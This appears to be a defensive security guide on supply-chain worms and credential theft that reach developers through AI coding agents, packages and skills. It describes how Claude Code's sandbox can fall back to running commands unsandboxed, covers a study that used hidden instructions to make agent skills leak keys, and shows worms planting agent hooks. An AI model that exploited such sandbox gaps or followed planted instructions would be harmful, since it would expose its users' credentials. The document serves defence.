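If a model is available only as a pickle file, the safest choice is to use a different model. Someone who needs that model can load it in an isolated container with a current version of PyTorch, leave the restriction on, and save the weights as safetensors. Other machines can then use the converted file without opening the original. If the file won't load with the restriction on, the user should find out which function the file references before going further.

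## Which credentials the code can reach, and how to limit them

Once an attacker's code runs, through an install hook, a skill or a model file, it usually looks for credentials. It rarely has to break any protection to find them, because it inherits three things from the user who started the agent:

- Files, including key files that have nothing to do with the task.
- Environment variables. Each program normally passes a copy of its variables to the programs it starts. A key that a developer set for one tool can therefore also reach the agent, the package manager and any install hook.
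- Logged-in sessions. After a login, a browser or command-line tool stores a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A thief who copies the token can often use it on another machine without the password or the second factor.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this inheritance ambient authority, a term from security research. The agent's own login can be exposed in the same way. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* says any program running as a Mac user could read Claude Code's stored login in one silent step. The same step returned the credentials of connected MCP servers, and an attacker could use both the login and those credentials from another machine.

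### Where credentials sit

A developer's laptop usually holds the widest variety of credentials. The home directory contains SSH keys, cloud profiles, registry tokens and the logins of coding agents. Project folders often contain environment files with database passwords and API keys, and browser profiles store login sessions and wallet extension data. The fake Paperclip skills led agents to a payload that tried 127 such locations.

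A build server tends to have fewer credentials, but they are often more powerful, such as those used to publish a package or change a production system. The build service passes them to each job as environment variables, or lets the job request a short-lived token.

Programs on a cloud machine can get credentials even if it has no key file. They can request temporary credentials for the machine's role from a metadata service, which is available at an internal address. Containers run by Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, often have a token file for the same purpose. Datadog describes a credential-stealing toolkit that tries environment variables, token files, metadata services and every saved profile, so deleting the key files from a cloud machine would not have protected it.

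### What each type is worth to a thief

The times in this table are rough, because they depend on how much the thief has automated.

| Credential | What a thief can do | How fast | Can the owner revoke it? | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key or recovery phrase | Transfer everything the wallet controls | Seconds to minutes | No, the owner can only move the funds first | Almost never |
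| Package or source-code token | Publish malware in the owner's name, change projects, copy private code | Minutes | Yes | Partly. A registry can remove a bad version, but some machines will already have run it |
| Cloud key | Copy data, read more secrets, start or delete machines | Minutes | Yes, though temporary credentials may work until they expire | Partly. Backups restore deleted data, but nobody can recall a copy |
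| AI provider key or login | Run models at the owner's expense, and sometimes read stored files or use connected services | Seconds | Yes | Partly. The provider may cancel the charges, but the thief keeps any data |

Cryptocurrency wallets are the worst case because anyone with the keys can move the money without going through a bank. Wallet software can recreate the keys from a list of words called a recovery phrase, so stealing the phrase is enough. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes a worm whose operator accidentally demonstrated this by putting their own twelve-word phrase in the malware, apparently so that it would not steal from them during testing. JFrog's researchers needed about three lines of code to turn the phrase into the address of the wallet, which was a nearly empty one used for testing.

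Malware can use stolen package tokens automatically. Satou (2026), in *IronWorm Returns as jscrambler, Rustier Than Ever*, analyzed the malware used in the July attack on the jscrambler package. The malware checks whether a stolen npm token works, lists the packages its owner can publish, and looks up which are most popular. It then adds an install hook to a package's newest version and uploads the result to npm. Revoking the token prevents further uploads but doesn't help people who have already installed a compromised version.

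A cloud key often gives access to other credentials. Once Datadog's toolkit has access to an Amazon account, it reads every value in the account's secret stores across all 17 default regions. If the owner disables only the first key, the thief still has all the other credentials.

### IronWorm and the interest in AI keys

JFrog found the IronWorm malware in June 2026, in npm packages from the developers of the WeaveDB database. An install hook started a Linux program that checked 86 environment variables, 14 of which hold keys for AI services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini. The program also looked for more than twenty credential files, including the logins of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Another part of the malware altered the desktop wallet Exodus so that it captured the password and recovery phrase when the user unlocked the wallet, which encrypting the wallet's file would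 not have prevented.

The list shows that attackers want AI keys, but not how much they earn from them, because adding a name takes almost no effort. JFrog has much better evidence of how the attackers used stolen source-code access. They pushed 57 malicious commits to projects in nine GitHub organisations. The worm gave each commit the date of the project's last genuine change, so one appeared to be 13 years old. It also signed commits "claude", which made a new build hook look like routine work by an AI assistant. The attackers also published malicious versions of all the compromised account's npm packages.

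JFrog does not report what happened to any stolen AI key. Check Point's researchers used a redirected Claude Code key to reach colleagues' files, but they were testing a flaw. A company can check whether a thief has used its keys by looking for unfamiliar activity in the provider's usage records, which is easier if each project has its own key. A spending limit caps the bill but doesn't protect the files a key can reach.

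Attackers have kept targeting these keys. By mid-November, JFrog had reported hijacked versions of agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building agents, that collected Azure identities, build tokens and AI developers' secrets each time Python started. The July version of IronWorm had added older kinds of targets, including the browser wallets MetaMask and Trust Wallet, VPN settings, and the vaults of the password managers 1Password and Bitwarden. A thief normally needs the master password to open a copied vault, but Satou found that the malware also requested the contents of one Linux password store directly, which can work while the store is unlocked. SafeDep's *Official jscrambler npm Package Compromised Across Multiple Releases* also lists browser profile data and sessions for the games service Steam among the targets.

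### Skills that leak keys by accident

A credential can also leak through a skill whose author meant no harm. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. They searched the code and instructions for risky handling of secrets, then had Claude Code run the 3,156 skills they flagged, using fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on a normal task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the content it had to read. Three reviewers then compared the behaviour of the 1,427 suspicious skills with their stated purpose, because many honest skills have to send a key to the service they use.

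The researchers confirmed that 520 skills leaked credentials, about 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless. The careless skills had 1,371 separate flaws:

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in debug messages or other output | 1,007 | 73.5% |
| Writing a secret into the code, documentation or settings | 249 | 18.2% |
| Passing a secret in a command's arguments or a web address | 110 | 8.0% |
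| Leaving a secret in temporary files or command history | 5 | 0.4% |

Debug messages are so common here because developers print values to check their work and forget to remove the print statement. In an ordinary program, the text may never leave the terminal, but an agent's harness adds a skill's output to the model's context, where an attacker's instructions may get the agent to repeat it. One Google Workspace skill printed an access token and the refresh token that a program uses to get new ones.

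Chen and colleagues classed 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable in normal use, but the danger is less immediate than that figure suggests. In 394 skills, the secret appeared in the output, so an attacker would still need a way to get it out of the session. Chen and colleagues also counted 237 skills that leaked at most once in three normal runs, because these leaked when the researchers planted hostile instructions. In 68 skills (13.1%), the code sent credentials to an attacker.

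Of the 107 skills with hardcoded secrets, 72% had signs of AI-assisted development in their commit messages. The study gives no such figure for skills without hardcoded secrets, so it can't show that AI tools caused the problem.

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where a secret was in the code. The same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Deleting a published key from the code doesn't disable it, so its owner also has to revoke it with the service that issued it. Chen and colleagues suggest that harnesses remove anything that looks like a credential from debug messages before passing them to the model.

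### What the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes cover

A sandbox is a set of limits the operating system enforces on a running process, regardless of the model's output. Both coding agents have one, but their defaults differ. The Codex column is based on documentation from June and July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
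| Reading key files | Allowed unless the user forbids it | A permission profile can forbid it |
| Network access | In an ordinary session, the user decides on each new domain | Off unless the user allows it |

Claude Code's sandbox hides credentials only if the user names each file and variable to protect. According to Anthropic, it has no built-in list of credentials, and sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer by default. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so hooks and local MCP servers still run with the user's full access.

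Two fallbacks can quietly remove the sandbox's protection, but teams can switch off both. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt. The sandbox doesn't work on Windows itself, so users there have to run Claude Code in a Linux environment or a virtual machine.

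Codex users can write a profile that denies access to environment files or the SSH folder, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the cloud version makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. But setup is also when the environment installs packages and has network access, so a malicious install hook could read the secrets and send them out. Teams can reduce this risk by installing packages in an earlier step that has no secrets.

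For sessions without permission prompts, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the entire agent process in a container, virtual machine or sandbox. However, a container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can take anything inside the container, including the Codex login.

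### Tokens that expire or can do very little

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. If a cloud login expires after an hour, a stolen copy will no longer work a month later. But an hour is enough for malware that tests and uses tokens automatically. Malware that is still running on a machine that can request tokens may also be able to get a new one. IronWorm contained code to do this in build systems, where it could obtain a publishing token through trusted publishing without having to steal a stored one.

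Narrow rights help even against fast malware, because a stolen token that can only read one repository can't be used to publish a package. OpenAI applies the same idea to its own keys. A program that connects a customer's environment to OpenAI's agent service gets a key that can do nothing else. Narrow tokens take more effort to set up than broad ones, because someone has to work out which rights each task needs.

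### Brokers and hardware keys

A credential broker is a separate program that uses a key on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds the key. Claude Code offers a version of this called masking, which works as follows:

1. The user marks a credential and names the sites that may receive it.
2. The agent's commands see a placeholder instead of the real value.
3. A command sends a request containing the placeholder.
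4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

Malware that copies the environment variables would get only the placeholder. Anthropic's cloud sessions use a similar arrangement for GitHub, keeping the user's token outside the virtual machine and more limited credentials inside it.

Masking controls where a key goes, but while the session lasts, malicious code can still send harmful requests through the proxy, such as one that deletes a repository, if the token allows it. A broker that also checks what each request does is safer but takes more work to build. Masking also depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If a user masks part of a file and the search pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default.

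A hardware key keeps its secret in a chip that signs requests without releasing the secret. Malware can't copy the key, but it may be able to request signatures while the device is connected, so the device should require a touch for each use. A hardware wallet also shows the recipient and amount on its own screen, so a user who checks it can spot a changed address. None of this protects a recovery phrase typed into the computer, or the session token a website issues after login. Because wallet thefts are hard to reverse, large amounts of cryptocurrency shouldn't depend on any key stored on a machine where an agent installs software.

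### Controlling where the machine can connect

An egress allowlist lists the only network destinations a machine or process may contact. It can stop a theft even after the malware has read the files. The July version of IronWorm sent its commands through the anonymity network Tor, but uploaded the stolen data directly to a public file-sharing site. A strict allowlist would have blocked both routes. OpenAI uses this kind of policy for its own staff's Codex sessions and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

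One broad entry can undermine an allowlist. Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can let data out, because anyone can have an account there. IronWorm also had a second method for stealing secrets, which could replace a project's GitHub workflow with one that saved the project's secrets as an ordinary build file. The attackers could then have downloaded the file from GitHub without using an outside server, though JFrog never saw them do this.

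Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the domain name a program requests, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to disguise its real destination. Stricter control requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Where possible, the allowlist should run outside the machine it protects. With administrator rights, IronWorm could hide its processes and connections from the usual Linux monitoring tools, but its traffic would still have been visible to a firewall elsewhere on the network.

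### Illustrative example: one developer, ten credentials

In this invented example, a developer's home directory contains seven credentials: an SSH key, a cloud key, an npm token, a GitHub token, browser sessions, wallet data and the agent's login. The project's environment file contains a database password, and two environment variables contain an AI provider key and a deployment token.

File isolation hides the home directory from the agent's commands but leaves the project and the environment variables readable. The network allowlist contains a read-only package mirror and the AI provider. A malicious package then runs during the tests.

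| | No isolation | File isolation | File isolation plus egress allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory (7) | Read and sent | Hidden | Hidden |
| Project file (1) | Read and sent | Read and sent | Read, direct sending blocked |
| Environment variables (2) | Read and sent | Read and sent | Read, direct sending blocked |
| Total the code can read | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total it can send directly to the attacker's server | 10 | 3 | 0 |

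The last three credentials (the AI key, database password and deployment token) are not safe. The code can use the AI key from where it is running, because the provider is on the allowlist. If the provider accepts file uploads, the code could also include a key for the attacker's own account and upload all three secrets there. Moving the password and token out of the agent's reach and putting the AI key behind a broker would leave the code no useful secrets to read, though it could still run models at the developer's expense.

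Switching on Claude Code's sandbox without changing anything else gives a different result from any column. The malware could read all ten credentials but could not contact a site that the user had not approved. One careless approval would expose ten credentials instead of three.

### An agent that can deploy

These limits interfere with real work, since Docker and most database connections don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Users usually get around this by exempting the command, which then runs with their full access. An exemption can allow more than it appears to. For example, if a user exempts the Docker command that starts a project's containers, Claude can edit the file that the command reads and then run the result outside the sandbox. A strict sandbox with several such exemptions may protect less than a looser one with none.

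Deployment is harder still, because any setup that lets an agent deploy may also let malicious code in its session deploy. The team can limit this power by giving the agent a token that only lets it ask a separate deployment service to release a particular commit. The service has its own keys, accepts only commits that a person has reviewed, and waits for approval before changing the production system. Malicious code then couldn't upload its own program or read the production database's password, but it could still request an old version with a known flaw or hide a change in a proposal that the reviewer might miss.

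The drawback is that someone has to be available to approve releases, and too many requests would cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. A team can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent deploy freely to a test system that has made-up data and no access to production. For a small website with good backups, even automatic releases to production may be a reasonable risk. For a service that holds customers' money or medical records, one bad release can do much more harm than a delay.

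## How the attacker stays and spreads: the ChainDrop worm

If malware steals a publishing token, the attacker can add the same malware to the owner's packages, and people who install those packages may have their own tokens stolen. A worm automates this. On 4 August 2026, the ChainDrop worm spread from one maintainer's projects to 444 npm packages in under four hours. It could also change a victim's repositories so that the malware restarted after the victim deleted the package.

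### A poisoned release from the real project

The attack began with keyv, a small library that stores data for other programs. Likhith (2026) reconstructed the attack in *ChainDrop npm Worm* for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems. The attacker controlled the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer. How the attacker gained access to the account is unknown, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*.

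At 09:02 UTC the attacker pushed a commit that looked like preparation for version 6.0.0. It changed one line in each of 26 files, as a genuine release commit would, but also added two malicious files and a preinstall hook. The attacker included a test that checked for the hook, which made the hook look like an intended feature, and deleted the test 21 minutes later. The project used a setting outside the repository to keep version 5 as npm's default download, but the attacker changed the release script so that a file inside the repository overrode it.

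The project's own workflow built version 6.0.0 and published it at 09:35, so the release had a valid provenance attestation. By 10:28 the attacker had used two more of the maintainer's repositories to release ten other infected packages, including cacheable, flat-cache and file-entry-cache. The compiled library code in keyv was identical to the previous release's, so a reviewer who compared only that code would have found nothing.

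Few people choose these packages by name. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) gives a common route: the code checker ESLint needs file-entry-cache, which needs flat-cache, which needs keyv. These indirect installs are why *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) could report such a large number. But the two billion covers every version of the packages. npm made an older keyv the default again around 11:15, about 100 minutes after the malicious release. At keyv's usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, all its versions together would get about 1.5 million downloads in that time. Many of those would have been older versions, because projects built for version 5 usually don't accept version 6 automatically. The infected flat-cache and file-entry-cache releases were small updates, which npm installs more readily.

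### How one installation leads to the next

1. Someone installs an infected package on a laptop or build server. The hook downloads Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and uses it to start the payload.
2. The payload collects credentials and tests any npm tokens. According to Microsoft, it checks whether a token can publish packages and skip two-factor authentication.
3. It asks npm which packages the token's owner may publish.
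4. It downloads the latest release of each one, adds itself and the hook, raises the last part of the version number and publishes the result.
5. Someone installs one of those packages, and the payload looks for tokens on that machine.

The attacker doesn't have to do anything between these steps, and the worm needs no server of its own to spread. Unit 42 found that the infected packages still worked, so users had no crash to investigate.

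Most of these later releases should have been easier to recognise than keyv 6.0.0. The worm altered finished packages instead of source code, and Microsoft found that many had no matching commit or tag in the project's repository. Likhith says the worm attached valid provenance attestations to the packages it republished, but Unit 42 found that the code for this could run only in one workflow of one project, the JavaScript client for the search engine OpenSearch. Unit 42 never saw it run. If Unit 42 is right, a missing attestation would have exposed many of the republished packages whose earlier releases had one.

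### From one package to 444

Likhith's timeline shows when infected packages from each publisher began to appear. The running total below counts all of a publisher's infected packages as soon as the first one appears, so it may be slightly too high in the middle rows.

| Time (UTC) | Infected packages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | keyv | 1 |
| 09:38 | One package from an unrelated publisher | 2 |
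| 10:09 to 10:14 | Nine from the cacheable project and one from another publisher | 12 |
| 10:19 | 42 from Ornikar | 54 |
| 10:28 to 10:37 | Ten from four publishers, including Deliveroo and Picsart | 64 |
| 10:39 | 152 under the names @onereach and @or-sdk | 216 |
| By 13:20 | 141 from ServiceTitan and 87 others | 444 |

The total rose 18-fold in the 25 minutes before 10:39, then roughly doubled over the next two hours and 40 minutes. It grew in jumps because some stolen tokens gave the worm permission to publish far more packages than others. Packages under three names, @servicetitan, @onereach and @or-sdk, account for 293 of the 433 that the worm republished. npm also began removing infected versions at 10:39, which probably slowed the spread.

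The first republished package appeared three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. An automated build could have installed keyv and had its token stolen in that time, or the attacker may already have had the token. The timeline is not enough to tell which.

The worm published an average of about five versions of each package, or 2,212 in total, including the original 11. Unit 42 saw one package get a second new version after six minutes and a third 70 minutes later. Each new version gave automated builds another chance to pick up the malware.

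Other published totals are lower because they count only part of the same outbreak. Semgrep's *It’s not npm-ver yet* (2026) gives 1,557 versions of 435 packages, and CSA Singapore gives more than 1,300 versions. SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise* puts the last known infected release at 13:18, which fits Likhith's timeline.

### Secrets in memory and in the cloud

A build on GitHub Actions runs under a program called the runner, which receives the secrets a job needs. GitHub hides these values in the logs, but the runner holds the real ones in memory. ChainDrop used administrator rights on the build machine to read that memory and pick out the values marked as secret. It also looked for the short-lived identity tokens that builds use for trusted publishing.

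This gave the worm secrets that were never in a file, so searching the build machine afterwards won't show what the worm took. The team has to look up which secrets the job received and assume it copied all of them.

ChainDrop also used the cloud keys it found instead of just copying them. With an Amazon key, it checked which account the key belonged to, listed the secrets stored there in 16 regions, and read every one it could access with the key. It did much the same with Kubernetes and Vault, a program for storing secrets. If a build had a cloud key for uploading a website, and that key also had permission to read every stored secret, the worm could get the production database's password even though it was never on the build machine.

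The worm could send the data to a server or to a public repository that it created in the victim's GitHub account. It looked up the server's address in a program on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of the attack, the operator changed that address with a single transaction, without updating any copy of the worm. Microsoft says the worm tried the server first, while Zscaler says it tried GitHub first, so defenders should account for both.

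Unit 42 found 453 public repositories, in five accounts, that matched the worm's pattern. This figure can't be used as a count of ChainDrop's victims because the oldest repository dates from 11 May, almost three months before the attack, and Unit 42 had not confirmed that the five accounts belonged to victims.

In some cases the worm also put a stolen GitHub token in a public commit message, using simple encoding that anyone can reverse. Other copies of the worm searched GitHub for these messages and used any token that still worked. A victim's token could therefore help infect organisations with no connection to that victim.

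### What remains after the package is gone

With a stolen GitHub token, the worm could add workspace hooks for VS Code and Claude Code to every branch the token allowed it to change. A colleague who had never installed an infected package could then start the malware by opening the project. The attacker had put the same kind of hooks in keyv's repository half an hour before the first infected release. Marinho points out that a security engineer who cloned keyv to investigate could start the malware the same way, and so could an AI agent asked to look at the repository.

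The Claude Code hook may not have worked. Unit 42 found that the script it started looked for the payload in the wrong folder, so only the VS Code hook led to working malware. An attacker could easily fix that mistake, so defenders should remove both hooks.

ChainDrop also contained an installer for a token monitor, a background service that the operating system starts automatically. The monitor could run an attacker's command if the owner of a stolen GitHub token revoked it. According to Marinho, the Linux version could keep running after the user logged out.

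Analysts disagree about whether the worm ever installed this service. Marinho and Zscaler say it did. Microsoft found the installation only in a fallback that ran under certain conditions, and Unit 42 found no code in the program to start the installer. Microsoft and Unit 42 list the same hash for the payload, so they analyzed the same version. Defenders should look for the service, but its absence doesn't show that a machine is clean.

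The worm gave "claude" as the author of the commits that added the hooks, as IronWorm had done in June. Git accepts any author name, so the name isn't evidence that Claude was involved. It helps the hooks stay in the repository, because a team whose agents commit changes every day may not look closely at one more commit. Reviewers can check which account pushed the commit.

| What remains | Where it is | How it causes harm again |
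|---|---|---|
| Workspace hooks | Branches on GitHub and every copy of them | Someone opens the project |
| Background service | The user's home directory and startup settings | The operating system starts it |
| Infected versions of the victim's packages | npm, caches, company mirrors and container images | Someone installs them |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker's server or a public repository | The attacker logs in |

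Deleting keyv removes its folder from the project, but none of these things are in that folder. Correcting the registry isn't enough either. Unit 42 describes a case where the default version on npm was clean again, but lock files, caches and saved build images still pointed to the infected version or contained it.

Stolen credentials can give an attacker lasting access without any malware. According to Datadog, the first Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 with the help of tokens that had been stolen three weeks earlier and that their owners had not replaced. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) describes a similar failure at Aqua Security, which makes the vulnerability scanner Trivy. Attackers stole a token from Aqua in late February 2026. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

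### Added SSH keys

The attackers behind PromptMink and the altered Claude Code extension kept their access in a different way, by adding their own SSH key to the list of keys that may log in to the victim's machine. Replacing the victim's own SSH key wouldn't remove that access, because the attackers' key is a separate entry in the list.

An added SSH key works only if the attacker can connect to the machine. Cloud servers often accept SSH connections, but laptops usually don't. The altered Claude Code extension mostly failed to get around this limit. Where the key works, the attacker can log in at any time without running malware that antivirus software could detect.

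ChainDrop's hooks don't need an open connection, but someone has to open the project before they run. They can reach more people than an added SSH key, which affects one machine, because everyone who downloads the branch gets a copy. An investigator can check a machine's SSH keys in a few minutes by comparing them with the keys its owner recognises. To check for hooks, the investigator has to search every branch of every repository that the stolen token could change.

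### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

ChainDrop descends from the Shai-Hulud worm. This table is based on Zscaler's timeline and leaves out some smaller waves.

| Date | Wave | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | First npm worm to copy itself, into up to 20 packages per maintainer |
| November 2025 | "The Second Coming" | Used Bun, infected up to 100 packages per run and could erase the home directory if the theft failed |
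| April and May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | Published with valid provenance and added hooks for VS Code and Claude Code |
| June 2026 | Miasma and Hades | Miasma used a different payload file for each infection, and Hades spread to PyPI |
| July 2026 | AsyncAPI attack | Ran when a program imported the package, not during installation |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | Looked up its server through Ethereum and took more secrets from Kubernetes and Vault |

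Much of what made ChainDrop alarming was already several months old. The worm's method of reading build secrets from memory dates from November 2025, according to Likhith. Unit 42's history of these attacks places the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance in May 2026. ChainDrop's speed wasn't unusual either, since attackers had infected 323 packages related to Alibaba's AntV charting tools in under an hour in May.

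The Ethereum lookup was new, and because of it, blocking a known address may work only until the operator's next transaction. The worm also had a new routine for OpenSearch. In that project's release workflow, it would have used the build's own identity to publish an infected package. It would have added a dependency named like the project's real packages instead of an install hook, so a search for new hooks would have missed it. In the project's other workflows, the worm would have stopped without stealing anything, which made it harder for the maintainers to notice.

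### Who was responsible, and what they took

Mini Shai-Hulud came from TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals data and extorts its victims. The worm's source code appeared online in May 2026. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) reports that TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack using the worm. The group scored contestants by how many downloads their compromised packages had, which encouraged them to attack popular ones.

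Zscaler links ChainDrop to TeamPCP, but Unit 42 says it can't tell whether TeamPCP or someone else using the public code was responsible. Unit 42's caution seems right, because similar code proves little once anyone can download it. Likhith suggests that the operators speak Russian, since the worm stops on machines set to that language, but this is weak evidence because anyone can add such a check.

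On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them. Police announced the charges the next day at a press conference, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). They said the group's malware may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They estimated the cleanup costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures cover all of the group's alleged activity. The FBI's representative spoke of an attack in March, and nobody at the press conference mentioned ChainDrop.

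No confirmed total of the losses from ChainDrop is public. The worm published packages under the accounts of at least a dozen organisations, so it must have had working publishing credentials for them. Unit 42 also saw it run in ten separate environments. Much less is known about what the attackers did with the other credentials. Grafana Labs, a victim of the May wave, confirmed that attackers had downloaded its source code but not altered it.

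The arrests did not end the attacks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in early September the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases, 111 days after its last appearance. In October the worm reached the official Tensorlake package. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) warns that revoking a stolen key could trigger file deletion in that attack too. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) treats Tensorlake and ChainDrop as examples of the same loop of stealing credentials and republishing packages. That similarity doesn't show that the same people were responsible.

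### Signs that a worm is spreading

Each of these signs can have a harmless cause, but two or more within a few minutes are a strong reason to investigate.

- Releases that nobody planned, especially ones with a new install hook or a large unreadable file. If a developer installed an infected package, Unit 42 advises checking every package that the developer's npm account can change, even unrelated ones.

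- New workflow files. ChainDrop used names that sound like GitHub's own tools, such as "Run Copilot" and "codeql_analysis". Both workflows saved all of a project's secrets as a downloadable build file, which an ordinary workflow has no reason to do. The worm could also delete the branch afterwards, so investigators should check GitHub's records of past runs and deleted branches as well as the files that remain.

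- Settings changed across many branches. A developer might add a hook to one branch to set up a project. The same files appearing in the .claude and .vscode folders of dozens of branches, within minutes, is much harder to explain. A search of only the main branch could miss this.

- New public repositories. ChainDrop gave the ones it created the description "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again". A later worm could use any description, so an organisation should get an alert whenever one of its accounts creates a public repository.

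- Build steps that contact unusual hosts. When Likhith ran keyv 6.0.0 in a test build, the installation downloaded Bun from GitHub, contacted three Ethereum services and then connected to the attacker's server. Only the last of these was malicious in itself, so a list of known bad addresses would have caught little. But installing a storage library shouldn't involve a blockchain. Once investigators know an attacker's address, they can also search the records of past builds for it. StepSecurity found the worm this way in the public builds of Backstage, a tool for managing software projects.

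Likhith argues that an egress allowlist would have stopped the attack at the start by blocking the Bun download. This works only if Bun isn't already on the machine and the list doesn't allow all of GitHub, which many builds need.

Build logs may contain more direct evidence. On a developer's computer, the worm moved to the background and let the installation finish normally, but on a build server it kept running within the build job. Unit 42 found that it wrote its own debug messages to the job's log.

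## What to do when a malicious artifact may have run

Teams usually revoke tokens as soon as they learn that malware has stolen them. Marinho considers this the right reaction to almost every supply chain attack, but not to ChainDrop. The worm could leave a program on the victim's machine that reacts when a stolen GitHub token stops working, so a team that revokes the token too early may lose the machine's files.

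### The order of work

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running. This stops further uploads, and the token monitor can't find out that someone has revoked the token. Shutting down would erase the machine's memory, which may contain evidence, and Deepwatch warns that a restart may trigger the malware again.

2. Copy the evidence before deleting anything. The token monitor removes its own files after it reacts or after 24 hours. One of those files records when the monitor started, which helps to date the theft. Another contains the attacker's command, which investigators should read as text and never run.

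3. Decide whether the code ran. The answer determines how much of the remaining work is necessary. If the records can't settle it, assume that the code ran.

4. Disable persistence. Stop the monitor, and remove startup entries, unfamiliar SSH keys and hooks. Otherwise, the malware could steal the new credentials as well. If the code did run, rebuild the machine afterwards, because the attacker's server could send the worm any further code and a list of known files may be incomplete.

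5. Move wallet funds and replace credentials, using a clean machine. Wallets come first because nobody can reverse a theft. A second person can move the funds while the first three steps are still under way. Revoke npm tokens next to stop the worm from publishing, then GitHub, cloud and other credentials. Creating a new token isn't enough, because the old one may still work.

6. Clean the repositories. This comes after the credentials because an attacker with a working token can put the malicious files back. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In keyv's repository, a reset removed the malicious hooks from a release branch, and a new commit restored them just over a minute later.

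7. Check published releases. Withdraw any malicious version as soon as someone finds it, but do the full count after revoking the tokens, so that the attacker can't add to the list.

8. Warn the people downstream. The complete list of versions depends on the previous step, but the first warning should go out as soon as the team has confirmed one malicious release.

### The token monitor

Sources differ on what the monitor does when a token stops working. Marinho and Likhith say it runs a handler, a command supplied by the attacker. Zscaler first says it deletes the user's home directory, then that it may do this or run other code, depending on the variant. Microsoft calls the handler destructive.

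The worm's source code, which TeamPCP published in May, explains most of the difference. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes how the monitor works:

- Once a minute, it uses the stolen token to contact GitHub.
- If GitHub answers with an error that indicates a revoked token, the monitor runs the handler.
- The default handler deletes the home directory, but an operator can supply a different command.
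- After 24 hours, the monitor stops.

Both descriptions are therefore correct. The hashes that Datadog Security Labs published in May and August are identical, so ChainDrop contained the same installer as the published code. The match doesn't show which command ChainDrop's operator would have used. Marinho points out that the operator could change the command remotely, so nobody can rule out deletion in advance.

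It is less clear whether ChainDrop ever installed the monitor. Datadog Security Labs calls its files dormant, which supports Unit 42's finding that nothing in the program started the installer. In the May version, the worm installed the monitor only if the token's owner did not belong to a GitHub organisation, so many company developers probably never had it. But related malware has the same trap. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes a version that wipes the home directory when someone revokes the token.

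Some advice doesn't mention the monitor. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) tells victims to revoke their GitHub tokens and treats a threat in the worm's commit messages as intimidation. CSA Singapore also recommends replacing credentials. This advice may have done no harm in August if the monitor was never active. Still, disconnecting a machine takes a minute, and a deleted home directory may be impossible to restore.

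The monitor can act only if it receives a response from GitHub, so it can't act on a disconnected machine. The team has to disconnect every machine that may have held the same token, because revoking it affects all of them. Cutting the connection completely is better than using a web filter, because the monitor might treat the filter's error page as a response from GitHub.

Marinho removes the monitor before revoking anything. This is safest for the machine, but the attacker can keep using the token in the meantime. If all the affected machines are offline and the cleanup will take hours, it seems better to revoke the token from a clean machine straight away. Each affected machine should then stay offline until someone has removed its monitor or rebuilt it. If a machine has to stay online, someone must remove its monitor before revoking the token.

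Waiting 24 hours for the monitor to stop is a bad alternative, because ChainDrop needed less than four hours to spread to 444 packages.

### Deciding whether the code ran

| Case | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Listed but not installed | A manifest or lock file names the exact malicious version, but no machine, cache or installation log contains it | Remove the entry and check whether anyone opened an infected repository. If not, keep the credentials |
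| Installed with hooks blocked | The files are on disk, and complete logs show that nobody imported or used the package | Delete the files and clear the caches. If the logs have gaps, treat it as executed |
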